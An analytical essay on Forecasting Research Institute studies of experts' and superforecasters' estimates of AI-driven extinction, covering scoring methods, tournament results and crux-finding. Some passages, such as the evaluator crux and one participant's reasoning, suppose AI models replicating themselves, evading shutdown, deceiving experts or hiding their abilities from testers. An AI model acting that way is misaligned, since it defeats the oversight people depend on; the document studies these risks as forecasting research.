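Phil Tetlock's research team told applicants in the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would compete on both accuracy and persuasiveness. Teammates judged persuasiveness by voting on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. The organizers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on the shorter-range questions. They used a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting what she believes.

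Because a bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate forecasters, the organizers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had proposed this method for questions that can't be scored soon, or ever. It divides good forecasters into two groups and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Scott Alexander summarized the idea in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten: if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for everyone to choose.

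Forecasters could also converge on other answers. Suppose three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could guess zero with no effort, estimate 100 million after a quick search, or estimate 500 million after serious modeling. If all three say zero, none of them can gain by switching alone, so that outcome is stable. Karger and colleagues rule it out by assuming that at least one participant always works hard, that the others know this, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone who works hard expects the others who do so to reach the same answer.

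The last assumption is the doubtful one for AI risk. Experts and superforecasters spent months on the question and still differed by a factor of about eight. A person paid to predict the superforecasters' median therefore earns money by knowing how superforecasters think, whether or not they are right. An expert with private information also gains nothing from it unless the other group is likely to have it too. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

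One experiment tested whether paying people to predict superforecasters' answers improves their accuracy. About 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon resolve. A third were paid for accuracy, a third for predicting what superforecasters would say, and a third received no payment for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. This is good evidence that the method works on short-range questions, where superforecasters have earned trust, but not that it works on questions about 2100.

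The 2021 paper also applied the method to policy by asking superforecasters to predict one another's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect Covid deaths. The forecasters had to imagine each policy starting immediately with everything else unchanged, so that nobody would forecast more deaths under a mask mandate just because governments impose mandates when deaths are rising. A funder who wants to know what a grant would cause should word the question the same way.

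In the tournament, each person gave three numbers for a long-range risk: their own forecast, a prediction of the superforecasters' median, and a prediction of the experts' median. The tournament paid for accurate predictions of the two medians, but not for accurate forecasts of the risk itself. The published medians for 2100 come mainly from the participants' own forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of every risk. This may not mean that the better judges were less worried, because the superforecasters' advantage at this task came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often compare notes. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Part of the pattern could also arise because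 people assume that others think as they do. In that case, someone whose own estimate is 20% will miss a median of 3% by 17 points, while someone near zero will miss it by about three.

### The forecasts, and how little they moved

These were the final medians for 2100. The experts in each row about a particular cause are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
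|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About the same |

The groups agreed on the last row, where there is a long record to count from, which suggests that experts don't just give higher numbers to everything. Still, individuals who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, and an experiment on an AI model would do little to change that belief.

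The forecasts of extinction from AI changed more than most. The superforecasters' median went from 0.5% in the first stage to 0.38% in the last, and the experts' went from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and from a factor of 12 to a factor of about 8. The measure of disagreement used in VOD fell by around 60%.

Both medians went down, so the superforecasters did not move toward the experts, and it is not clear that the experts were persuaded either. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the expert median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that those who left would have moved much, but he told Rodriguez and Harris that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes in belief, and that news during those months could also have lowered the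 forecasts. Overall, he called persuasion "largely a wash". Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also concluded in the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side had materially moved the other.

Some of the exchanges help explain why. An expert would say a forecast was based on Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the two would keep repeating themselves. People converged more easily when someone pointed out a specific fact that the other had overlooked. The teams also disagreed about questions that no lab experiment could settle, such as whether an AI would bother to hunt down isolated tribes, which it would have to do to get the human population below 5,000.

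### Agreement about the near term

The most important result for a funder is that the participants most and least worried about AI often agreed about short-range AI developments, as Rosenberg and colleagues noted when they planned the follow-up. The institute compared the most worried third of participants with the least worried third and found surprisingly similar forecasts on the 45 shorter-range questions. If both groups expect much the same from the next few years, what happens in those years won't show which group was right about extinction.

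The agreement extended to some longer-term forecasts. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. They expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050 respectively. These differences are real but small compared with the eightfold gap on extinction. The groups disagreed much more about how such systems would affect the economy. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%.

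Karger's explanation is that an exponential curve looks almost flat near its start, so people who expect very different futures can make the same forecast for 2024. The 2025 journal article reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the distant future. It suggests instead that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of an embarrassing result. The data fit both explanations, because someone who expects a slow start and then explosive change will give ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100, and so will someone who is careful only when the forecast is going to be checked.

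The groups may still have disagreed about what the answers would mean for the risk of extinction. The tournament could not show whether they did, because participants were not asked what they would believe if a question came out one way or the other.

A questionnaire after the tournament included a few conditional questions. Among those who answered it, the superforecasters had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% in the tournament, and the experts had put it at 2%. When asked to suppose that AGI, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, had arrived by 2070, their estimates rose to 1% and 6%. The ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six, and the gap in percentage points nearly tripled. Most of the disagreement would remain even if the superforecasters accepted the experts' view of when AGI will arrive.

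Near-term questions closer to the teams' actual arguments might divide the two camps better than the tournament's questions did. The organizers chose theirs to cover several fields, not to divide the camps, and many of the AI questions tracked performance, spending or economic growth. The teams often argued instead about whether engineers could align AI with human values, whether regulation would work, and whether people would hand control to systems they knew to be risky.

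The questionnaire also asked participants how they would allocate money and researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, and of the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they divided $50bn from scratch. Both groups might therefore give the same advice to a foundation deciding whether to spend more on AI safety. Choosing between AI safety projects is harder, because the groups disagree about where the danger would come from.

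### What had happened by 2025

Participants made their last forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (the higher total apparently counts each date separately). The institute published the scores in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarized them in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

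Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
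| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts assigned each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This counts in the experts' favor, but the four results are not independent evidence, because they all depended on the same surge in language models. The gap also shows that the two groups agreed less about the near term than it seemed. Groups with similar median forecasts can still assign quite different probabilities to unusually fast progress, so a funder looking for questions that separate the camps might do better to ask about extreme results than typical ones.

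Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were worse. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The two groups scored almost identically over all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups did much better than the public but failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

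The institute then compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. Karger had predicted a muddled result the year before. The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence of no relationship than they seem, because a score that mixes hydrogen prices with mathematics benchmarks is a poor measure of judgment about AI, and noise in the scores would hide a modest relationship. Still, a funder can't yet use these track records to decide which camp to believe. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. AI experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

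### The critics

Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before the tournament. He suggested that some of the "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms, and that even a smart person could not absorb the subject in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, gave a similar account. He thought the discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The organizers asked people to spread their effort over at least 15 questions, but he would have concentrated on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was another round of hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look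 closely. His one clear success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's mathematical work on causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable.

Other participants recalled worse experiences of the tournament. In one team, only about a third of the members joined the discussion. Some people gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though the later deadline includes the earlier one. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted video calls instead of written threads.

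Karger accepts some of this criticism. He read the discussions as they happened and found some of them excellent, while others felt like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Next time he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. He also points out that critics can always say participants should have spent longer. The institute tested that complaint in 2023 by recruiting people who disagreed and having them discuss only AI for many more hours. The two sides still barely converged.

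The tournament had too few machine-learning specialists. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom and AGI, so one or two different recruits could have changed the median. Karger would like to sample from a defined list of perhaps 2,000 people, as some surveys of conference authors have done. That would show whether specialists in general share the tournament experts' fears or whether the recruiting favored worried people, though not whether the fears are justified.

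The effect of how the question is asked may be a more serious problem. When the organizers surveyed the public on the same risks, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. When they asked again with a list of rare events and their known odds, such as death by lightning, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents were just picking the lowest number on the list. When the organizers removed the smallest odds, several people chose the new minimum.

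When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, nobody had tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to probabilities and may be less easily swayed. It would be cheap to assign them at random to one format or the other. The result would affect any ranking of cruxes, because under the averaging rule someone who starts at one in 30 million can expect at most a one-in-300,000 chance of ever reaching 1%.

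## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied which findings would change people's minds about AI, a question its tournament had not asked. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for an eight-week project to find cruxes, the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides came to understand each other fairly well but hardly changed their forecasts, and that they shared only one good crux.

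### Who took part and what they did

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study, recommended most of the concerned group. The institute expected everyone in that group to put U above 10%, but three started at 10% or lower. The group's lowest starting forecast was 4%, close to the skeptics' highest of 3%.

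A collapse counted toward U only if the population stayed below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers thought the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

The skeptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky that sets out the case for concern, and most of them attended three question sessions with outside experts. Everyone argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls.

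Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the best of them into a set of 33 questions and a set of four. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each question in the first set and about an hour on each in the second. Three of the four hour-long questions were more careful versions of ten-minute ones.

### The forecasts after eight weeks

| Probability of U | Start | End |
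|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and one of them went from 60% to 30%. These three were responding to the news more than to the skeptics. A fourth had learned that our species' record of wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had assumed. A fifth, partly because of the forum, gave more weight to an AI takeover that didn't kill everyone at once. The sixth gave no reason.

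The three participants who cited politics also raise a doubt about the method. When the researchers asked about particular policies, concerned participants often said that seeing them adopted would not change their forecasts much. Then a change in the political mood moved some of their forecasts a long way, even though no law had passed. Kahneman had noticed that people change their minds less than they predict. These participants changed theirs more than they predicted, but in both cases people were poor at predicting how much their views would change.

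Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One of those who raised their forecasts had told a caller that they had perhaps a 50% chance of changing the forecast in the next seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. The skeptic then realized that this meant the current forecast was too low, as the averaging rule implies, and multiplied it by ten. Another at one point doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher.

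So little change in belief is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations described some change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent 31. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for concern rest on theory instead of evidence. The concerned group summarized the skeptics' case with the same points in similar words. The skeptics also summarized the concerned group's case well, listing fast progress, competitive pressure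 on AI companies, the unsolved problem of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), and instrumental convergence.

This answers much of the charge that the skeptics had never engaged with the arguments. But the test is modest, because people can list an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and the researchers judged the match themselves. Their digest of the concerned group's summaries also has no heading for the skeptics' points that there is little reason to expect AIs to want to harm people and that 2100 is too soon, although individual participants touched on both. These omissions matter because Rosenberg and colleagues later name timing and the goals of AI systems as the main themes behind the long-term disagreement. The evidence against misunderstanding seems "moderate", as the paper's summary calls it, rather than "strong", as its conclusion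 does.

Teshi, a concerned participant, offered another explanation. (The report gives skeptics aliases starting with A to K and concerned participants aliases starting with P to Z.) Teshi wrote that skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. Suppose each list has four items. If each step toward disaster has a 30% chance, the risk is under 1%. If each condition for survival has an 80% chance, the risk is 59%. Neither set of numbers looks unreasonable by itself. If an experiment doubled one of the skeptic's probabilities to 60%, the skeptic's estimate of the risk would still be below 2%.

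### The questions that mattered to each group

The table shows four of the best questions for each group, ranked by percent of maximum (POM), the share of a person's greatest possible belief VOI that the question provides. All resolve by 2030.

| Group | Question | Chance of yes | U after yes | U after no | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of U | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
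| Concerned | Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.04% |
| Concerned | Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.51% |
| Concerned | Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.35% |
| Skeptics | The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
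| Skeptics | Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Skeptics | Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| Skeptics | A leading model shows that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 5% | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Every figure is a separate median, so a row can mix several people's answers and doesn't have to obey the averaging rule.

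Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would not have moved at all if the alignment researchers had become less worried. One skeptic, Gus, explained that these researchers think so differently that a change in their views would give him no reason to change his own. The concerned group gave the superforecasters' opinions a little weight, at 0.43% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of persuasive new evidence than that they were simply conforming. The question is therefore informative but not very useful, because it does not identify the evidence.

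The report says that the two lists of top cruxes otherwise have nothing in common, but this depends on ranking the questions by median VOI in absolute terms, which puts the question about evaluators eighth for the skeptics. Ranked by POM, which allows for the skeptics' very low starting forecasts, the same question comes second for them and belongs on both lists. The rest of the lists differ, with the concerned group's questions mostly about whether alignment is solvable and the skeptics' about whether the means to kill everyone will exist and whether AIs will seek power.

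Individuals had better cruxes than their groups did. The median POM of each person's own best question was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% in the skeptical group. Some of this gap reflects real variety within the groups, and some is luck, since the highest of more than 30 rough estimates will usually be too high.

### Questions that scored zero

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median member of both groups. One was whether American growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Participants pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe. The others asked whether:

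- AI would write published review articles and popular apps without help
- Democrats and Republicans would split over AI
- the government would require testing before deployment
- scientists in other fields would endorse instrumental convergence
- researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AIs pursuing instrumental goals, such as self-preservation

The last result is surprising because both groups thought instrumental convergence was important to the risk. The question's wording explains much of it. Ume, in the concerned group, thought such examples would be easy to produce and so would be weak evidence. Gus had already reviewed a paper claiming to have found one. Wesley said the answer would depend entirely on who decided what counted. A question about whether developers would shut down an expensive model for seeking power scored higher, but still only 0.38% for the concerned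 group and 0.04% for the skeptics. A zero in this study can therefore mean that people rejected the test even though they thought the subject was relevant.

### The best convergent crux

The evaluator question was whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild". ARC Evals, since renamed METR, tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities. With 11 people on each side, there were 121 possible pairs. One version or the other of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs, and the next best question was the top crux for only seven.

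The pair with the median result was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned. Blake put the probability of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Pooling their odds gives a probability of 22.2%. The last column shows the log measure of disagreement used in value of discrimination (VOD).

| | Blake's U | Yael's U | Gap in points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
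| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Weighting the last two rows by 22.2% and 77.8% gives an expected disagreement of 0.466, which is 5.35% less than now.

Rosenberg and colleagues also say that the gap should shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, but weighting their own gaps of 30.3 and 19.2 points by the same chances gives about 21.7, a reduction of 1.0 point. They appear to have applied the percentage from the log measure to the raw gap, since cutting 22.7 by 5.35% gives almost exactly 21.48. They seem to have done the same with the report's main example of a divergent crux, printing an expected gap of 33.1 points where direct weighting gives about 32.9. The errors are small and don't affect the rankings.

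Blake and Yael would converge only if the answer were no. A yes would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. Similarly, a no would slightly lower the concerned group's median and barely change the skeptics' median. Some skeptics would react strongly to a yes but thought a yes was unlikely. Gus, who gave it a 3.5% chance, would go from 0.5% to 5%, and Kim, who gave it a 0.1% chance, would go from 0.02% to 5%.

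The 5.35% expected reduction in disagreement depends on using the pooled probability of a yes. The expected reduction is 9.6% using Blake's own probability of 15%, but using Yael's 31.5%, disagreement is expected to grow by 0.2%. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, and Blake moves too little to close the gap. Any expected convergence therefore depends on Yael having overestimated the chance of a yes.

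The pooled weight matters even more for another pair, Flint and Riley, whose reported reduction is 23%. Flint, a skeptic, put the chance of a yes at 1%, and Riley put it at 55%. The reduction would be about 2% if it were calculated from Riley's own forecast.

### Questions expected to widen the gap

The question that would increase disagreement most, by 10.33% for the median pair, was whether three of the five alignment researchers would halve their estimates of U. Riley started at 30% and gave a yes a 20% chance. A yes would have lowered Riley's estimate to 15%, and a no would have raised it to about 34%. Claire, a skeptic who started at 0.0000001%, gave a yes a 1% chance and would have kept the same estimate either way. A yes would bring their estimates closer, but pooling their odds gives it only about a 5% chance.

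The skeptics' forecasts were so low that, in most pairs, the gap between the two forecasts nearly equaled the concerned person's forecast. The sign of the VOD therefore depends mainly on whether the skeptic expects the concerned person to receive good or bad news. Blake thought an alarming finding was less likely than Yael did, so he expected Yael to become less worried. Claire thought a reassuring change of mind was less likely than Riley did, so she expected Riley to become more worried.

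The same reasoning applies to a question about AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had published 12 tentative ideas for American policy, and the ten-minute question was whether at least four would be in force by 2030. A yes would have made every concerned participant less worried. The median concerned participant gave it a 65% chance and the median skeptic 15%. It was the second most divergent question resolving by 2030, at −7.10%. In the one-hour version, which required five of the 12, the concerned group's figure fell to 36%, the skeptics' rose to 50%, and the expected divergence disappeared.

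Participants also disagreed about whether rapid economic growth would make AI more or less worrying. The median concerned participant thought it 43% likely that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median skeptic thought it 2% likely. If this happened, ten of the 22 participants would have been more worried, eight less worried, and four unmoved. The concerned group itself split six to five. Vincent would have raised the estimated risk from 30% to 60%, because AI able to produce such growth would probably also be able to do terrible harm. Stella would have lowered it from 10% to 1%, because the question excluded output from AI outside human control, and such growth would therefore mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. These answers suggest that economists and AI researchers should spend as much time on what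 such growth would mean as they do on whether it will happen, which they often debate.

### What each side expected the other to learn

The researchers also recalculated each group's VOI for each question using the other group's probability of a yes. By this measure, the concerned group expected the skeptics to learn about 120 times as much from the evaluator question as the skeptics did, which moved the question from eighth to second on the skeptics' list. The skeptics expected the concerned group to learn about half as much from it as that group expected.

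These differences arise because the skeptics expected to change their forecasts a lot after an event that they thought very unlikely and the concerned group thought quite possible. A contract that pays $100 if the event happens would be worth $25 to the median concerned participant and $1 to the median skeptic, so both should be happy to trade it at $10.

### Disagreements that 2030 will not settle

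Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics, and three of the 11 skeptics said never. Skeptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

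At one participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI, or people using it, could cause over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
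| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree less about whether AI will do great harm than about when. This is partly true, but the groups had different harms in mind. The concerned group put a 12% probability on AI intentionally causing extinction before 2100, while the skeptics put 0.02%. The skeptics gave widespread misery a higher probability than the concerned group did. The groups also disagreed widely on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, with the concerned group at 32% and the skeptics at 1%, so their dispute is about more than whether a few people would survive.

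A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study objected to its focus on extinction. The reader thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely, but otherwise agreed with the concerned group. The reader also asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow the advice of AIs that served them well. Without an answer, it is hard to interpret a forecast that AI will displace humans in 2045 or 2450.

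### How far to trust the rankings

The study had only 11 people in each group. To see how much this mattered, the researchers drew new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again for each new group. Among the concerned, the questions about growth by 2070 and about the alignment researchers stayed near the top in almost every draw. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of draws, but the order of most of the remaining questions was largely due to chance. This procedure measures only how much the rankings could vary by chance among similar people. It can't show how skeptics from outside the forecasting community, or concerned people whom Open Philanthropy would not have recommended, would have answered.

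Participants answered three questions twice, once after ten minutes' thought and once after an hour's. Only the evaluator question gave a similar result both times, with an expected reduction in disagreement of 5.69% in the ten-minute version and 5.35% in the one-hour version. The policy question went from strongly divergent to neutral. The third question, about two AI disasters of increasing size, went from mildly convergent to mildly divergent. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast to 37% if the answer were yes. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%.

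The starting forecasts also shifted during the study. The Forecasting Research Institute warns users of its data that a person's probability for U may differ between questions. Yael's starting probability for U, for example, was 22.9% for the evaluator question and 17.5% for one about robots. Some differences between questions may therefore reflect when people answered them.

Calculating the forecasts after a no is a particular weakness for the evaluator question, because all the convergence between Blake and Yael comes from a no. Nobody asked Yael whether several years without an alarming finding would really lower the estimate to 19.4%. The researchers did drop 13 of the 647 sets of forecasts as impossible or implausible: six broke the rules of probability, and seven implied a 0% or 100% forecast after a no. Four of the 13 came from the skeptics' top question, which was about superforecasters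 changing their minds.

Participants also judged each question separately. If evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, AI is probably also writing better AI, so the effects of the two findings can't simply be added. But several surprises together might move people much further than any one would. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the questions they examined do not explain most of the disagreement, though they showed this only for single questions. Nobody knows what a skeptic would believe if ten of the questions were answered yes.

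People also disagreed about what a yes would involve. Blake's 15% was high for a skeptic because Blake thought a safety group might put a model under pressure in a test until it showed something that could count as a yes. Blake would have given a far lower chance to a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. Kim, who would have gone from 0.02% to 5%, was imagining an AI virus that nobody could find, so the two may have agreed more than it appears from their numbers. Eve suspected that safety groups would have an incentive to report a yes. A commenter on another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that the third ability, evading deactivation, had an easy reading and a hard one. On the hard reading, a leading model that needs specialized hardware would have to do the work of a team of engineers.

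### Signs and causes

Most participants seem to have treated a yes answer as evidence about what the world would be like, rather than as a cause of later events.

The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions, as in this hypothetical example of an AI safety law. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will look alarming by 2030. The risk of catastrophe is 40% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The law would cut the risk by a quarter in either case. Governments have a 70% chance of passing it if AI looks alarming and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

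- Risk if the law passes: (0.14 × 30% + 0.08 × 3.75%) ÷ 0.22 = about 20%
- Risk if it does not pass: (0.06 × 40% + 0.72 × 5%) ÷ 0.78 = about 8%
- Risk if someone could guarantee the law: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3.75% = 9%
- Risk if someone could block it: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

A forecaster who believed all this would be right both to say that news of the law should raise the risk estimate and to campaign for the law.

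In their explanations, participants often treated an event as evidence of something else. One question was whether someone would build a useful language model that never describes violence, with sound theoretical reasons to believe that it never would. If this happened, the concerned group's median risk estimate would have fallen from 25% to 8%. Several people explained that such a proof would mean researchers had come to understand these models well, though they didn't much care about the descriptions of violence themselves.

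A yes on the evaluator question would show both that models have dangerous abilities and that somebody was testing carefully enough to notice them. Zoe, in the concerned group, thought the second point outweighed the first. After a yes, Ume would have gone from 60% to 3%, reasoning that people would be unlikely to run such an open test on a system they couldn't trust, and that a hostile system clever enough to pass would probably hide its abilities.

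A funder who pays for an evaluation changes what its result means. Zoe would have been reassured to learn that people were testing AI models well without special help. If the test took place only because of a grant, a yes still shows that the models are dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that people would test them well without one. To find out how a result would affect forecasters' beliefs, the interviewer should tell them who is running the study and why, then ask for their forecasts after a yes and after a no.

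## Conditional trees built from interviews with experts

The 2023 collaboration did not establish how several answers together would change a forecast. In a Forecasting Research Institute project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and was published in August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues used a method that can combine answers. They interviewed people individually and helped each of them draw a conditional tree, which is a simple kind of Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of one event depends on others. Each event in the tree has a date, and the tree splits there into a branch where the event happens and a branch where it doesn't. The end of each branch gives the probability that the person would assign to the ultimate question (U) after seeing every answer along the way. Here, U was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

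### One interview

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviews followed these steps:

1. Give a probability for U. The interviewer asks for an overall figure and does not accept answers such as "very high if we do nothing".
2. Name the main forces that could raise or lower it.
3. Brainstorm events that could happen by a first date, usually 2030, that are at least 10% likely and that would raise the estimate a lot.
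4. Choose the best one, or join several with "and" or "or", and say what the probability of U would be if it happened.
5. Repeat for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070.

The interviewer drew the tree on a shared screen as it grew. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

McCaslin and colleagues identify each interviewee by two letters. CX proposed an event for each date. By 2030, AI would lock many people out of some important part of administrative life, as a blacklist does, and the response would be inadequate. By 2050, AI systems in control of physical things such as weapons would kill people, and again the response would be inadequate. By 2070, nobody would have built an aligned AGI.

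Staff then turned these ideas into questions that a judge could settle. The 2030 event became a list of five thresholds, and meeting any one would count as a yes. One was AI systems cutting off at least 1% of a country's people from their money for a year, and another was AI systems keeping 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. Staff dropped the condition about an inadequate response from the 2030 question but kept it in the 2050 question, which requires that AI kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and that a panel then find that the world's response has barely reduced the chance of a repeat.

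In the 2030 branch, for example, one superforecaster put U at 0.1%, gave the lockout a 0.5% chance, and would have raised that estimate of U to 10% if the lockout happened. By the averaging rule, the estimate would fall to about 0.05% if the lockout didn't happen. The question's percent of maximum (POM) is therefore 25% for this person. The experts who rated the same question gave a lockout a 37% chance on average, but it would only have about doubled their estimates of U.

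The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, which they later regretted. The interviews could therefore show how much an event would change an expert's forecast, but the researchers needed a separate survey to estimate its belief VOI.

### Which questions scored highest

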